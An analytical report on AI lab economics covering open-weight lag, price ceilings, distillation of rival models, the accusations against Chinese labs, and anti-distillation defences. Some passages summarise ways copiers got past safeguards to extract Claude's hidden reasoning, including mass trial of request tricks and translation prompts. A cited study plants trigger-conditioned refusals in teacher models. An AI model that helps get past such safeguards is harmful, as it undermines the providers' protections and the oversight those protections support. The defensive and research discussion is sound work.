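Open-weight models have narrowed the gap with closed models in hacking, though perhaps not lately. UK AISI found that open-weight models released between January and September 2025 lagged by 6 to 10 months, and those released in spring 2026 by 4 to 7 months. In September 2026, an American lab reported that Zhipu's newest model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release five months earlier. In October, Barry's *Open-weight models trail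 closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* scored Zhipu's GLM-5.3 for Epoch AI. Both measurements came after UK AISI saw a large jump in hacking ability in the closed models of April 2026 and warned that open-weight models might not repeat it.

Open-weight models now probably match a new closed model within two to four months on published tests, and within about six to eight months on private tests and long tasks. On Artificial Analysis' index, the gap fell from nearly ten months in December 2024 to between two and three and a half in mid-2026, so it has narrowed a good deal on published tests. The evidence that it has narrowed on private tests and long tasks is weaker. The difference between four months and eight matters a lot to a lab, because in the invented example, four more months without a rival would have doubled what the lab recovered, from $240 million to $480 million.

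### How an open-weight model caps prices

Competition among hosts keeps the price of an open-weight model near its serving cost, because they all sell the same model and none of them has to earn back the cost of training it. A closed lab then has to price against the hosts. A customer will stay with the closed model as long as its price, per finished job, is no higher than this:

highest closed price = open-weight price + value of the better work + cost of switching

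Suppose that hosts of an open-weight model charge $6 a job, that the closed model's better work saves the customer $3 in corrections, and that switching would cost the customer the equivalent of $1 a job. The lab can then charge up to $10. If competition among hosts lowers their price to $2, the lab's maximum falls to $6. A lab charging $10 would have to cut its price by 40% to keep these customers, and if it did so in time, none would leave. Counting the customers who switch therefore understates the effect of open-weight models. OpenAI's July price cut for Luna fits this pattern.

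The ceiling on prices can still be high. UK AISI compared costs on hacking tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task and the open-weight GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, a ratio of 2.5. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro cost 28 cents, a ratio of 45. Customers who paid Anthropic's higher prices either also had harder jobs to do or valued something other than the answers. Some of them would have found running a free model too much trouble. Mozilla's survey of developers found that open-weight models reach production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, and that developers who gave up on them mostly blamed the difficulty of operating them, not the price.

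The savings also look smaller when compared with a closed lab's own cheap models. CAISI looked for an American model with about the same ability and token prices as V4 Pro and found only OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven tests, but the results ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. For customers satisfied with that level of ability, much of the cheap competition already came from OpenAI itself.

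Hosts charge different prices for the same model. When Llama 3.1 405B came out in July 2024, Amazon charged about $5 per million input tokens and $16 per million output tokens, while Fireworks, a specialist host, charged $3 for either. Some hosts answer faster, promise more reliable service or already hold the customer's other data. Others run a compressed copy of the weights, which costs less and can give worse answers. The price ceiling is therefore a range, and a large company that buys only from its usual cloud provider faces the top of it. Few customers can run the best models themselves. According to Mozilla, the best model that fits on one server is ten index points below the leader, and the best that fits on one chip is 23 points below. Specialist hosts are no longer small. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks alone processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the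 volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March.

Open-weight prices can also rise. DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 on August 16, the first increase by an open-weight lab that Mozilla had recorded. But a lab that has published its weights can raise only its own price, and other hosts can keep charging less if their costs allow. Restrictive licences can limit this competition more effectively. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on China, found that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. If similar terms spread to hosts, fewer firms would compete to serve each model, and its price could settle well above the serving cost.

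The price ceiling applies only to work that an open-weight model can do. Interconnects, a newsletter by the researcher Nathan Lambert, describes enormous cost reductions once a permissively licensed model can handle a task, while the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. If a lab had no newer model to sell, the ceiling would apply to more of its work as open-weight models improved.

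### Why firms give weights away

*Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List* (Lambert, 2026) recommends Mark Zuckerberg's 2024 essay on Llama as one of the clearest explanations of why a company would spend a fortune on a model and then publish it. Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, argued that the company did not make its money by selling access to models, so giving them away cost it little, and that it did not want to depend on a rival's closed system. Since October 2026 Meta has also sold a model, and keeping that model's weights private protects the new income. The model it gave away alongside may attract developers and hold down the price of the cheaper models that OpenAI and Anthropic sell. Amazon, which published the weights of its Ergo model on December 1, has a simpler reason, since it rents out the chips on which customers would run the model.

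For Moonshot, a shortage of chips makes publishing a model's weights more attractive. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 on July 17, because it had run out of computing capacity. It planned to publish the weights by July 27, which would let other companies serve the customers Moonshot could not. Publishing weights also helps a Chinese lab win over foreign companies that would not send their data to China, because they can run the model on their own servers.

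The House committees see a national strategy, citing a directive from China's State Council to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence" and researchers at a state academy who described combining cheap exports with products that are hard to leave. They also say that state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing help the leading labs bear heavy losses. The committees have long regarded Chinese technology as a threat, and a government's plans don't show why any one lab published its weights. But whatever its motive, a lab with this support can keep publishing for longer than its sales would allow.

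### Whether they will go on

Alibaba launched its flagship Qwen4-Max in November 2026 without publishing the weights. It had also kept the weights of Qwen3-Max private in September 2025, while giving away smaller models in the same family. Epoch AI estimates that Qwen3-Max took about three times as much computing to train as the largest Qwen3 model that Alibaba gave away. Meta did much the same a year later, keeping its expensive model private and publishing a cheaper one.

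Open-weight models released up to early 2026 took little compute to train by frontier standards. By Epoch's estimates, DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, took 3.3 × 10^24 arithmetic operations, and Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24. GPT-5 took about 6.6 × 10^25, eleven times as much as K2.5. If open-weight labs have to spend on that scale to stay within a few months of the frontier, they will need income to match. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the long-term gap depends more on economics than on ability, because revenue pays for the next round of investment. A lab that lets every host sell its model gives up part of that revenue.

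Labs can earn more from their models without closing them altogether. Moonshot already sells a model for a week or two before it publishes the weights, and it could make that wait longer. This would delay competition from other hosts, while customers could still buy the model from Moonshot. DeepSeek's price rise and the stricter Chinese licences are other ways to earn more from a published model. The committees also note reports that the Chinese government has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

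The price ceiling near the frontier depends on open-weight models from a few firms. The timeline of important open-weight releases in *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists four between February and August 2026, all from Zhipu or Moonshot. If Chinese labs had stopped publishing before then, Ergo would have been the best open-weight model on December 3, and the lag would have been 177 days instead of 93. Amazon and Meta can fund open-weight models from their other businesses for as long as they think it worthwhile, and weights that are already public will stay in use whatever their makers decide.

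## Copying a stronger model by training on its outputs

The Chinese labs behind most of the leading open-weight models have far less computing power than their American rivals. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). American officials say Chinese firms keep up mainly through distillation, which means training on the outputs of American models. If that is right, a lab could earn money from its models for longer by keeping rivals from training on their outputs.

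### How one model learns from another

Distillation begins with prompts, the questions and tasks that cover the skills the copier wants. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert puts a typical set at about a million prompts and thinks that getting them is often the hardest part. The copier sends the prompts to the stronger model, the teacher, and saves its answers. It then discards bad answers, for example by running the code or checking a calculation. It trains the weaker model, the student, to predict the remaining text one token at a time, which makes the student more likely to write as the teacher would. The student also picks up the teacher's habits, which is why some Chinese models identify themselves as Claude.

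Developers copying a stronger model want its reasoning as well as its answers. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), researchers trained a small open-weight model, Llama-3.2-3B, on the outputs of commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Its score on a set of school maths problems rose from 0.8% to 3.4% after training on questions and final answers, and to between 52% and 55% after training on the commercial models' worked solutions. On harder competition problems, it scored 11% after training on answers alone and between 12% and 16% after training on worked solutions. *The Distillation Game* describes these as large gains, but the near-zero starting score suggests that the small model was partly learning how to set out an answer.

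Text is only part of what a teacher could provide. A model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then drawing one. Whoever holds the teacher's weights can train the student to match all of those probabilities. If p(w) is the teacher's probability for token w, and q(w) is the student's, training reduces this quantity at each position:

gap = sum over all tokens w of p(w) × log(p(w) / q(w))

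The gap is zero only when the two models give every token the same probability. A copier using an API normally sees only the token the teacher drew, and so can only train the student to make that token more likely, by reducing −log q(drawn token). Suppose the teacher gives three words probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The full probabilities would give the student that split at once, but each sample of text contains only one of the three words, so the student needs many samples to learn the split.

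Rare behaviour therefore tends to get lost. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), researchers made the teachers refuse almost every request that contained a trigger. Students trained on text inherited little of this habit, while those trained on probabilities could inherit much more. Broader abilities did pass through text, even when the text was only number sequences with no visible link to the test.

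A lab distilling its own model has the weights and needs no permission. OpenAI makes its mini models this way, and Epoch AI notes that human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes a newer use, in which labs train separate specialist models in fields such as maths and coding, then merge them into one student model. The student writes its own answers, and the specialists grade every token. DeepSeek built V4 this way. According to Alibaba's report on Qwen3, teaching small models with a large one takes about a tenth of the chip time that reinforcement learning would need. Distilling their own models is one reason labs can sell cheap models that come close to their flagships.

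A firm that distils a rival's closed model usually has only the model's text to work with, and the rival's terms of service forbid training on it. But anyone can download an open-weight model and see the probability it assigns to every possible next token.

### The bill for a copy

Suppose a copier collects one million answers from Anthropic's Opus 5.5, which costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Each prompt has 2,000 tokens, and each answer has 15,000, including its reasoning. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange.

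- Input: 2 billion tokens × $4 per million = $8,000
- Output: 15 billion tokens × $20 per million = $300,000
- Total: $308,000

The same answers from Fable 5.1 would cost $770,000, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Even much larger collections cost far less than a frontier training run, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The biggest campaign that Anthropic alleges involved 151 million exchanges, whose output would cost about $45 million at the same length and price. The actual cost may have been lower, because US security agencies say Chinese firms also bought monthly subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers. If so, the labs that sold the subscriptions paid for part of the copying.

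However, the copier may not be able to read all the output it buys. In the sample record from OpenAI's developer guide, the customer saw 162 of 1,186 output tokens. At that ratio, 15 billion output tokens would include about 2 billion readable ones, about half the 4 billion or so that Epoch AI thinks are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1.

The copier also needs a student model to train on the answers, so it must either train a base model on vast amounts of text or start from someone else's open weights. Reinforcement learning follows distillation. In this stage, the student attempts tasks that a computer can check, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Interconnects points out that the student must generate these attempts itself, and that doing so takes most of the computing in this stage. Someone also has to build the practice tasks and make sure the student cannot cheat on them.

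Epoch AI found that final training runs used less than half of the research computing at OpenAI, MiniMax and Zhipu. In theory, a firm that can learn from leading labs needs fewer experiments, so the final run should take a larger share of its budget. But MiniMax and Zhipu still spent much more on experiments than on final runs, which suggests that copying has not replaced their research.

### What carries over and what gets lost

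DeepSeek trained smaller models on R1's reasoning. Epoch AI compared their scores on two sets of competition maths problems, AIME and MATH, and on GPQA, a set of science questions.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Copy in Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Copy in Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
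| Copy in Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Copy in Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Judged by MATH scores alone, a model with a fifth of the teacher's active parameters appears to have kept nearly all of the teacher's ability. But on GPQA, where guessing among four choices scores 25%, the smallest copy did little better than chance. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) disputes the common assumption that a student that matches the teacher's headline score has kept the underlying ability. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) adds that a student can do well on tests while its probabilities differ greatly from the teacher's, and that its social biases can change in ways ordinary scores don't reveal. Epoch AI also finds OpenAI's mini models weaker at recalling facts. Losses like these may help explain why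 open-weight models lag further behind on private tests and long tasks than on published tests.

A student model can surpass its teacher if the teacher's outputs are filtered before training. If a teacher solves a hard problem 30% of the time, ten attempts have a 97% chance of including at least one correct solution (1 − 0.7^10). A student that trains only on correct solutions may then solve such problems more reliably than the teacher does. Using several teachers can also help, because one may be strong where another is weak. Reinforcement learning can improve the student further. In the experiments of *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it improved the reasoning of base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters more than distillation did.

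According to Interconnects, Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Opus, in large part because Anthropic had distilled it well from versions of Opus. A rival has a harder time because it can't start copying a model until that model is on sale. Epoch AI assumes that a new training run takes three months, during which the leading lab makes further progress.

### The accusations and the replies

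In a February 2026 memo to the House committee on China, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American labs' abilities, as quoted by The News. The Taipei Times (2026) reported that OpenAI had also detected new methods of evading its defences. Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleged that MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It also reported that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

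Anthropic next accused Alibaba in a letter to lawmakers, alleging 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5, according to Lawfare. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives much larger numbers.

| Lab | Period in 2026 | Alleged exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
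| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

Anthropic also says that SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, and that MiniMax set up a shell company to resell access to American models. It further alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, returned Claude's answers as their own, and saved exchanges for training. If so, anyone who tested Moonshot's or DeepSeek's models through the labs' own services may sometimes have been testing Claude. Tests that ran the published weights elsewhere would not be affected.

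Only Anthropic can see the records behind most of these claims. It competes with the firms it accuses, and its February post uses the campaigns to argue for limits on chip exports to China, a policy it already supported. But the claims are specific. For instance, Anthropic says it matched account data to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Even if every count is right, not every exchange was a training example. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected, and some of the traffic from Moonshot and DeepSeek served customers.

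None of the three labs accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the story, and Alibaba had not answered China's Global Times in June. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, who called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder". In September the Chinese government replied to an advisory from three US agencies. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry called the claims groundless, described distillation as common practice, and said that American firms had distilled Chinese models too. The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington punished Chinese firms. Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*,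 reports that the foreign ministry called the claims smears.

The commerce ministry has a point about American firms. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* gives the example of Thinking Machines, an American lab that used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start fine-tuning its own model. This was legal because Moonshot had published the model, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit the equivalent use of theirs. Anthropic accepts distillation as a legitimate method but objects to fraudulent accounts and copying without permission.

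Interconnects calls training on model-written text arguably the most useful everyday method researchers have. Labs have long forbidden rivals to train on their models' outputs, but they have taken no action against smaller developers. Critics also told Axios (*Anthropic's lonely island*) that Anthropic was an awkward messenger because it had paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. None of this excuses using stolen credit cards, but it means a ban on fraud would leave much lawful distillation in place.

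### How much of the catch-up it explains

The strongest claim comes from the NSA, CISA and FBI advisory to which Beijing was replying, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which calls distillation the core of six Chinese firms' development strategy. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* similarly calls it essential to the rise of Chinese models, based on Chinese research papers from 2024 to 2026.

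Some of the advisory's details are hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek copied to train R1 and V3, but those two models came out months after R1 and V3, so they could have helped only with later versions. It also says Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. But Moonshot unveiled K3 only weeks after Anthropic released Fable 5, so Lambert thinks training on Fable 5's outputs probably had no effect on K3.

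Lambert argues that distillation matters less than it did. It helps a model get started, especially in a field where the lab has no training data of its own, but much of the final ability then comes from a long programme of reinforcement learning. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, goes further and argues that Chinese labs could manage without copying American models and do it because it is cheaper. DeepSeek showed in its original R1 work that reinforcement learning alone could teach a base model to reason without examples from another model, although less efficiently. Western labs pay human experts billions of dollars to write out solutions, and Chinese labs could hire experts at home if they lost access to American models.

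Epoch AI takes a position between these. It guesses that distillation lets a lab reach a given broad level of ability with several times less computing, but doubts that the saving is as large as tenfold. A lab that has a tenth of the leader's computing and becomes three times as efficient has the equivalent of only 30% of it, so the lab will remain behind unless something else makes up the difference.

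Shared methods are one possible explanation for how trailing labs keep up. After OpenAI released o1, several labs built reasoning models within months, sometimes with several times less computing power. Knowing that something can be done, and roughly how, saves a lot of trial and error. Talent is another. Interconnects attributes the pace of open-weight labs on established tests to plenty of skilled researchers and enough computing power, with distillation helping their scores. Epoch AI gives both explanations less weight, because leading labs also read their rivals' papers and can outbid them for staff. It thinks Chinese labs have avoided falling far behind because the gap in computing power has not grown much.

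There has been one partial test of what happens without copying. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview, which it never sold to the general public, yet five months later Zhipu's newest model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview. This suggests a rival can match a model without access to it. But according to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking skills, gave up when Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, and turned to another American lab's best model. Keeping one model away from copiers therefore does little if a competitor sells a similar one.

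Distillation probably saves a follower months of work on a new kind of skill, and much less on skills that many models already have. If American labs stopped it, the lag would probably grow by a few months, then stop growing as Chinese labs hired experts and made more of their own training data. Interconnected expects a temporary setback that would hurt independent labs most, since large technology companies have data from their own products. Nobody has measured this directly, but if these estimates are right, rivals would still catch up somewhat later, and labs would still be under pressure to keep advancing.

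### Defences, and what they cost honest customers

Legal and trade penalties aside, a lab can make its outputs harder to collect or less useful for training. The most common defence is to hide the model's reasoning. OpenAI does this, Google stopped showing Gemini's reasoning, and Claude now gives a summary instead. According to *The Distillation Game*, a student model still learns something from summaries, though less than from the full reasoning.

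Copiers have also found ways to get the full text of Claude's reasoning. One lab sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each using a different trick, then built a larger campaign on the few that worked. Another asked Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into other languages. Anthropic has responded by preventing new API accounts from editing the messages that come before Claude's reasoning. These defenses also affect honest customers. They are charged for reasoning they cannot read, and not seeing it makes it harder to find out why an answer went wrong. The editing restriction also gives developers less freedom to trim long conversations.

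Per-account usage limits don't work well against a campaign that uses thousands of accounts. At its peak, Alibaba's alleged campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from about 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 each. One engineer running coding agents might send as many. Moonshot's forwarded requests came to fewer than six per account per day, so a limit low enough to stop them would also stop almost every paying customer.

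Labs therefore look for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods and synchronised timing, and ask suspicious users to prove their identity. These checks burden honest users whose behaviour looks unusual. They also can't catch a copier who uses credentials stolen from a legitimate company, or who buys saved conversations from a reseller, as SenseTime allegedly did.

Labs can also make their answers less useful for training. The US agencies advise labs to alter their responses subtly when they suspect copying, but a lab that suspects the wrong account will give a paying customer worse answers without telling them. Some methods change every answer. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) describes an earlier one that made the teacher's answers collapse if applied any more strongly. Even so, a student model reached 91% accuracy by training on the undamaged beginnings of the answers.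 The paper's own method changes the style of the answers. It works about as well as earlier defences and takes much less computing, but it had far less effect on multiple-choice tests.

*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) proposes a defence against copiers who use many accounts, and it is meant to leave each customer's answers as good as before. Normally, if a copier trains a student model on answers from K accounts that each ask T questions, the student's error on new problems shrinks in proportion to 1/√(KT), so using 100 accounts cuts the error to a tenth of what it would be with one. Under the simplest form of the defence, the error shrinks only as 1/√T, so extra accounts don't help. In the experiments, students did worse on maths and coding tests while individual users' answers remained good. The method does not stop a copier from learning from one very busy account, so it would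 still need to be combined with limits on use.

A lab can also decline to sell its best model, or sell it only to selected customers, as Anthropic has done with Mythos. Interconnects expects no leading lab to give up selling through an API soon, although a lab could restrict its newest models to its own finished products. Withholding a model protects its outputs, but the lab loses the sales it would have made before rivals caught up, which are the sales it was trying to protect.

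## What a model earns before it is overtaken

Rivals usually match a new model within two to eight months, so the lab's finances depend on how much the model earns in that time. According to *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026), Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, claim that each model earns enough to cover its own research and development, and that the company loses money only because it is already paying for the next, bigger model. If that is true, the premise that a model's margin shrinks before it has repaid its research is false.

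### How a lab can lose money on profitable models

Suppose a lab spends $1 billion creating a model, which earns $1.5 billion the following year after serving costs. Each new model costs and earns three times as much as the last. These figures are invented.

| Year | Earned by the model on sale | Spent on the next model | Lab's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3 | −1.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 9 | −4.5 |

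Each model earns 1.5 times its cost, but the lab loses more every year because its spending triples. If it instead spent another $9 billion in the fourth year, the model on sale would earn $13.5 billion and leave a profit of $4.5 billion. In general, if each model earns m times its cost and the next one costs g times as much, the lab loses money in any year when g is greater than m.

A lab whose models lose money would look much the same at first. If its models earned back only 80% of their cost, it would lose $1 billion, $2.2 billion and $6.6 billion over the same three years. The difference would show only in the fourth year, when this lab would still lose $1.8 billion with its spending held level. Growing losses are therefore consistent with both Altman and Amodei's account and the opposite one.

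Revenue has at least grown fast enough to make their story plausible. In Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei said that Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year since 2023 and reached $9 to $10 billion in 2025. Those must be annualized rates at the end of each year, because Anthropic's audited revenue for 2025 was $4.6 billion. Growth in total revenue still doesn't show that any one model repaid its cost.

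### GPT-5's four months

Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI had figures only for OpenAI as a whole, so they studied everything it sold while GPT-5 was its main model, which they call the GPT-5 bundle. The bundle covers the 127 days from GPT-5's release on August 7, 2025 to GPT-5.2's on December 11, and it includes the ChatGPT app, the API and older models such as GPT-4o. They did the study with the newsletter Exponential View and relied mostly on press reports about OpenAI's finances. In March 2026 they raised their estimate of serving costs.

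OpenAI's monthly revenue passed $1 billion in July 2025 and reached about $1.7 billion by December. An average of about $1.5 billion a month over four months gives $6 billion. Over the whole year, OpenAI took in $13.1 billion and spent about $8.8 billion answering requests. The bundle brought in a little under half of that revenue, so the estimate assigns it the same share of the cost of answering requests, plus a small amount for other equipment.

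| GPT-5 bundle | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 6 |
| Serving cost, for paying and free users | 4 |
| Gross profit | 2 |
| Staff who run the models and products | 1 |
| Sales and marketing | 0.5 |
| Legal, office and administrative costs | 0.2 |
| Research in the four months before launch | about 5 |

The estimated gross margin is about 30%, with a 90% confidence interval from 25% to 45%. After staff, marketing and offices, OpenAI roughly broke even before paying for research, and it then owed Microsoft about 20% of its revenue under an old agreement. Gross profit, the most generous measure, was still $3 billion short of the research bill. A gross margin of 45% would have raised gross profit only to $2.7 billion.

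GPT-5 had little time to do better, because Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably passed it within three months, and OpenAI rushed out GPT-5.2 in response. When Sevilla and colleagues added GPT-5.2 to their calculation, the longer bundle had earned about $4 billion by February 2026, against research costs of more than $7 billion. OpenAI was then taking in $2.1 billion a month, about $700 million of it gross profit. At that rate the bundle would have needed more than four more months to break even, but revenue was still rising, and Sevilla and colleagues thought it might take three.

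Free users account for much of the low margin. OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion in 2025 serving paying users and nearly as much serving free ones. Counting only the cost of paying users, its gross margin for the year was about 66%, within the 60% to 80% typical for software companies. At that margin, the GPT-5 bundle would have earned about $4 billion, close to the research bill. But OpenAI can't simply drop its free users, because the free service is its main form of advertising. In early 2026 it began showing ads to some of them, which would bring in money however strong its newest model was.

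### Whose research is it?

The $5 billion for research is the least certain number in the study. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI spent $15 billion on research and development in 2025. They counted only the spending between April 16, when OpenAI released its earlier reasoning model o3, and GPT-5's launch in August. They put this at about 35% of the year's total, allowing for rising spending.

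More research spending could be counted against GPT-5, because some of its reasoning ability came from o3 and o1 before it, and researchers learned from failed experiments what to avoid. Less could also be counted, because some of the work will go into GPT-6. There is no accounting rule for dividing a continuous research programme among the models it produces. But GPT-5 would have repaid its research by December only if OpenAI had charged it with about six weeks of research spending, so it would fall short under most ways of dividing the cost.

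Another approach is to compare a lab's sales with its research spending over the same period, whichever model the research was for. A lab that replaces its main model every four months has to cover four months of research spending with four months of sales. By this test OpenAI was even further behind, because it spent more on research while GPT-5 was on sale than in the months before. But the test counts spending on a bigger future model against sales of a smaller current one, which Altman and Amodei object to. The study compares past research spending with later sales, which is fairer to the labs, and GPT-5 fails that test too.

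Failing that test didn't make GPT-5 a bad investment. A strong model attracts customers who may stay for the next one, and it helps a lab raise money. Sevilla and colleagues think AI companies could well become profitable, and compare them with Uber, which lost $32.5 billion over 14 years before its first profitable year.

### Growth in computing or weak margins

A common reply to studies like this one is that labs' margins are fine and that they lose money because their computing grows so fast. A lab with a 50% gross margin takes in two dollars for each dollar it spends on serving, so, leaving salaries aside, it can spend as much on research computing as on serving and break even. If its total computing stayed constant, it could do this indefinitely.

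Now suppose the lab expects to have three times as much computing next year and to use half of it to serve customers. If it wants to put that same amount into research this year, it needs 1.5 times all the computing it has now for research alone. It has to rent more and pay with investors' money, so it loses money until growth slows.

The argument works for a gross margin of 50%. A lab breaks even on computing when research's share of its computing spending equals its gross margin. In 2025 OpenAI spent $8.8 billion on serving and $8.3 billion on research computing. Research was 49% of that total, while OpenAI's gross margin was 33%, and the $17.1 billion total exceeded its revenue by $4 billion. At a 50% margin, OpenAI would have earned $17.6 billion in revenue with the same serving costs, enough to cover the total. Slower growth would have helped OpenAI only if it had also cut its research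 computing by about half.

OpenAI's margin therefore mattered as much as its growth, at least in 2025. The company also spent about $6.7 billion on research staff, data and other research costs, which even a 50% margin would not have covered.

### How long a model has to keep earning

A model's profit usually falls after rivals catch up, as customers leave or the lab cuts the price. Let p be the model's gross profit in its first month, and suppose that the monthly figure halves every h months. After t months, the model is earning p × 2^(−t/h) a month, and adding up everything it has earned so far gives:

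lifetime gross profit = p × h / ln 2 × (1 − 2^(−t/h))

Here ln 2 is about 0.693. The part in brackets rises from zero towards one, so the total cannot exceed p × h / ln 2, or about 1.44 × p × h. A model that loses its customers quickly can therefore earn only a limited amount, however long it stays on sale.

Suppose p is $1 billion and the research cost $5 billion. The half-life then decides whether the lab gets its money back.

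| Months for profit to halve | Most the model can ever earn | Months to repay $5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $4.3 billion | never |
| 4 | $5.8 billion | 11.6 |
| 6 | $8.7 billion | 7.5 |
| 12 | $17.3 billion | 5.9 |
| Profit never falls | no limit | 5 |

Under the formula, a model never pays for itself if its half-life is shorter than 0.69 times the number of months it would need to repay its research at its first month's rate of earnings. In this example the threshold is about 3.5 months. The GPT-5 bundle earned about $500 million a month in gross profit and would have needed ten months at that rate to repay $5 billion, so its half-life would have had to be at least seven months.

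The formula is too pessimistic because it assumes that profit starts to fall on the day of release. Profit may instead hold steady until a rival matches the model and only then begin to halve. In that case, even a model whose profit halves every three months, which never paid off under the formula, can repay its cost. With a four-month lead, it earns $4 billion before the rival catches up and could earn up to $4.3 billion more afterwards, so it breaks even about five weeks after the rival arrives. With a two-month lead, it breaks even about seven months after release.

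Market growth helps in a similar way. If a model loses half its market share every three months while the market doubles every six, its profit halves only every six months (1/3 − 1/6 = 1/6). Under those conditions, the $5 billion model repays its cost in seven and a half months. Fast growth can therefore hide how quickly models lose market share, and models that paid for themselves in a fast-growing market might not do so once growth slows.

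The half-life also depends on how often labs release new models. If every lab released them half as often, existing models would stay competitive for longer and earn more, without being any better. A lab that slowed down alone would not get this benefit, because its rivals would keep releasing models that overtake its own.

### Anthropic's accounts

OpenAI's finances are known mainly through press reports, but Anthropic has made its own public in the prospectus for its planned share sale. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, gave the first detailed and largely audited account of a leading lab's finances. The amended filing of November 2, *S-1/A-1*, added third-quarter figures.

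Anthropic's accounts show a company in much better shape than OpenAI was in 2025. Anthropic reports its revenue per dollar of computing cost, which it calls compute efficiency. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that this was below 70 cents in the last quarter of 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, when computing cost $5.6 billion and revenue was $11.6 billion. The other two computing figures below come from applying the quarterly growth rates in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026).

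| 2026 | Revenue ($ billion) | Computing ($ billion) | Revenue per dollar of computing | Operating result ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 4.7 | about 3.4 | 1.4 | −1.7 |
| Second quarter | 11.6 | 5.6 | 2.1 | +1.0 |
| Third quarter | 17.0 | about 9.9 | 1.7 | −0.6 |

In the second quarter Anthropic's revenue covered serving, salaries and research on its next models, with money left over. Altman and Amodei's claim would hold even if the company lost money on the next model every year. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic has raised $141 billion from investors and still has $131 billion. The $10 billion difference is less than OpenAI spent on research in 2025. Anthropic's net loss of $80 billion in the first half of the year comes almost entirely from an accounting rule. Investors hold notes that will turn into shares, and as Anthropic's valuation rises, it has to record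 the increase in what it owes them as a loss, although it pays out no cash.

The gross margin is harder to work out because Anthropic uses the same computing for customers and research. If all the computing in the second quarter had gone to serving customers, the margin would have been 52%, and it would have been higher if some went to research. The same calculation gives at least 42% for the third quarter. Anthropic had projected a margin of around 40% in December 2025, according to Sevilla and colleagues.

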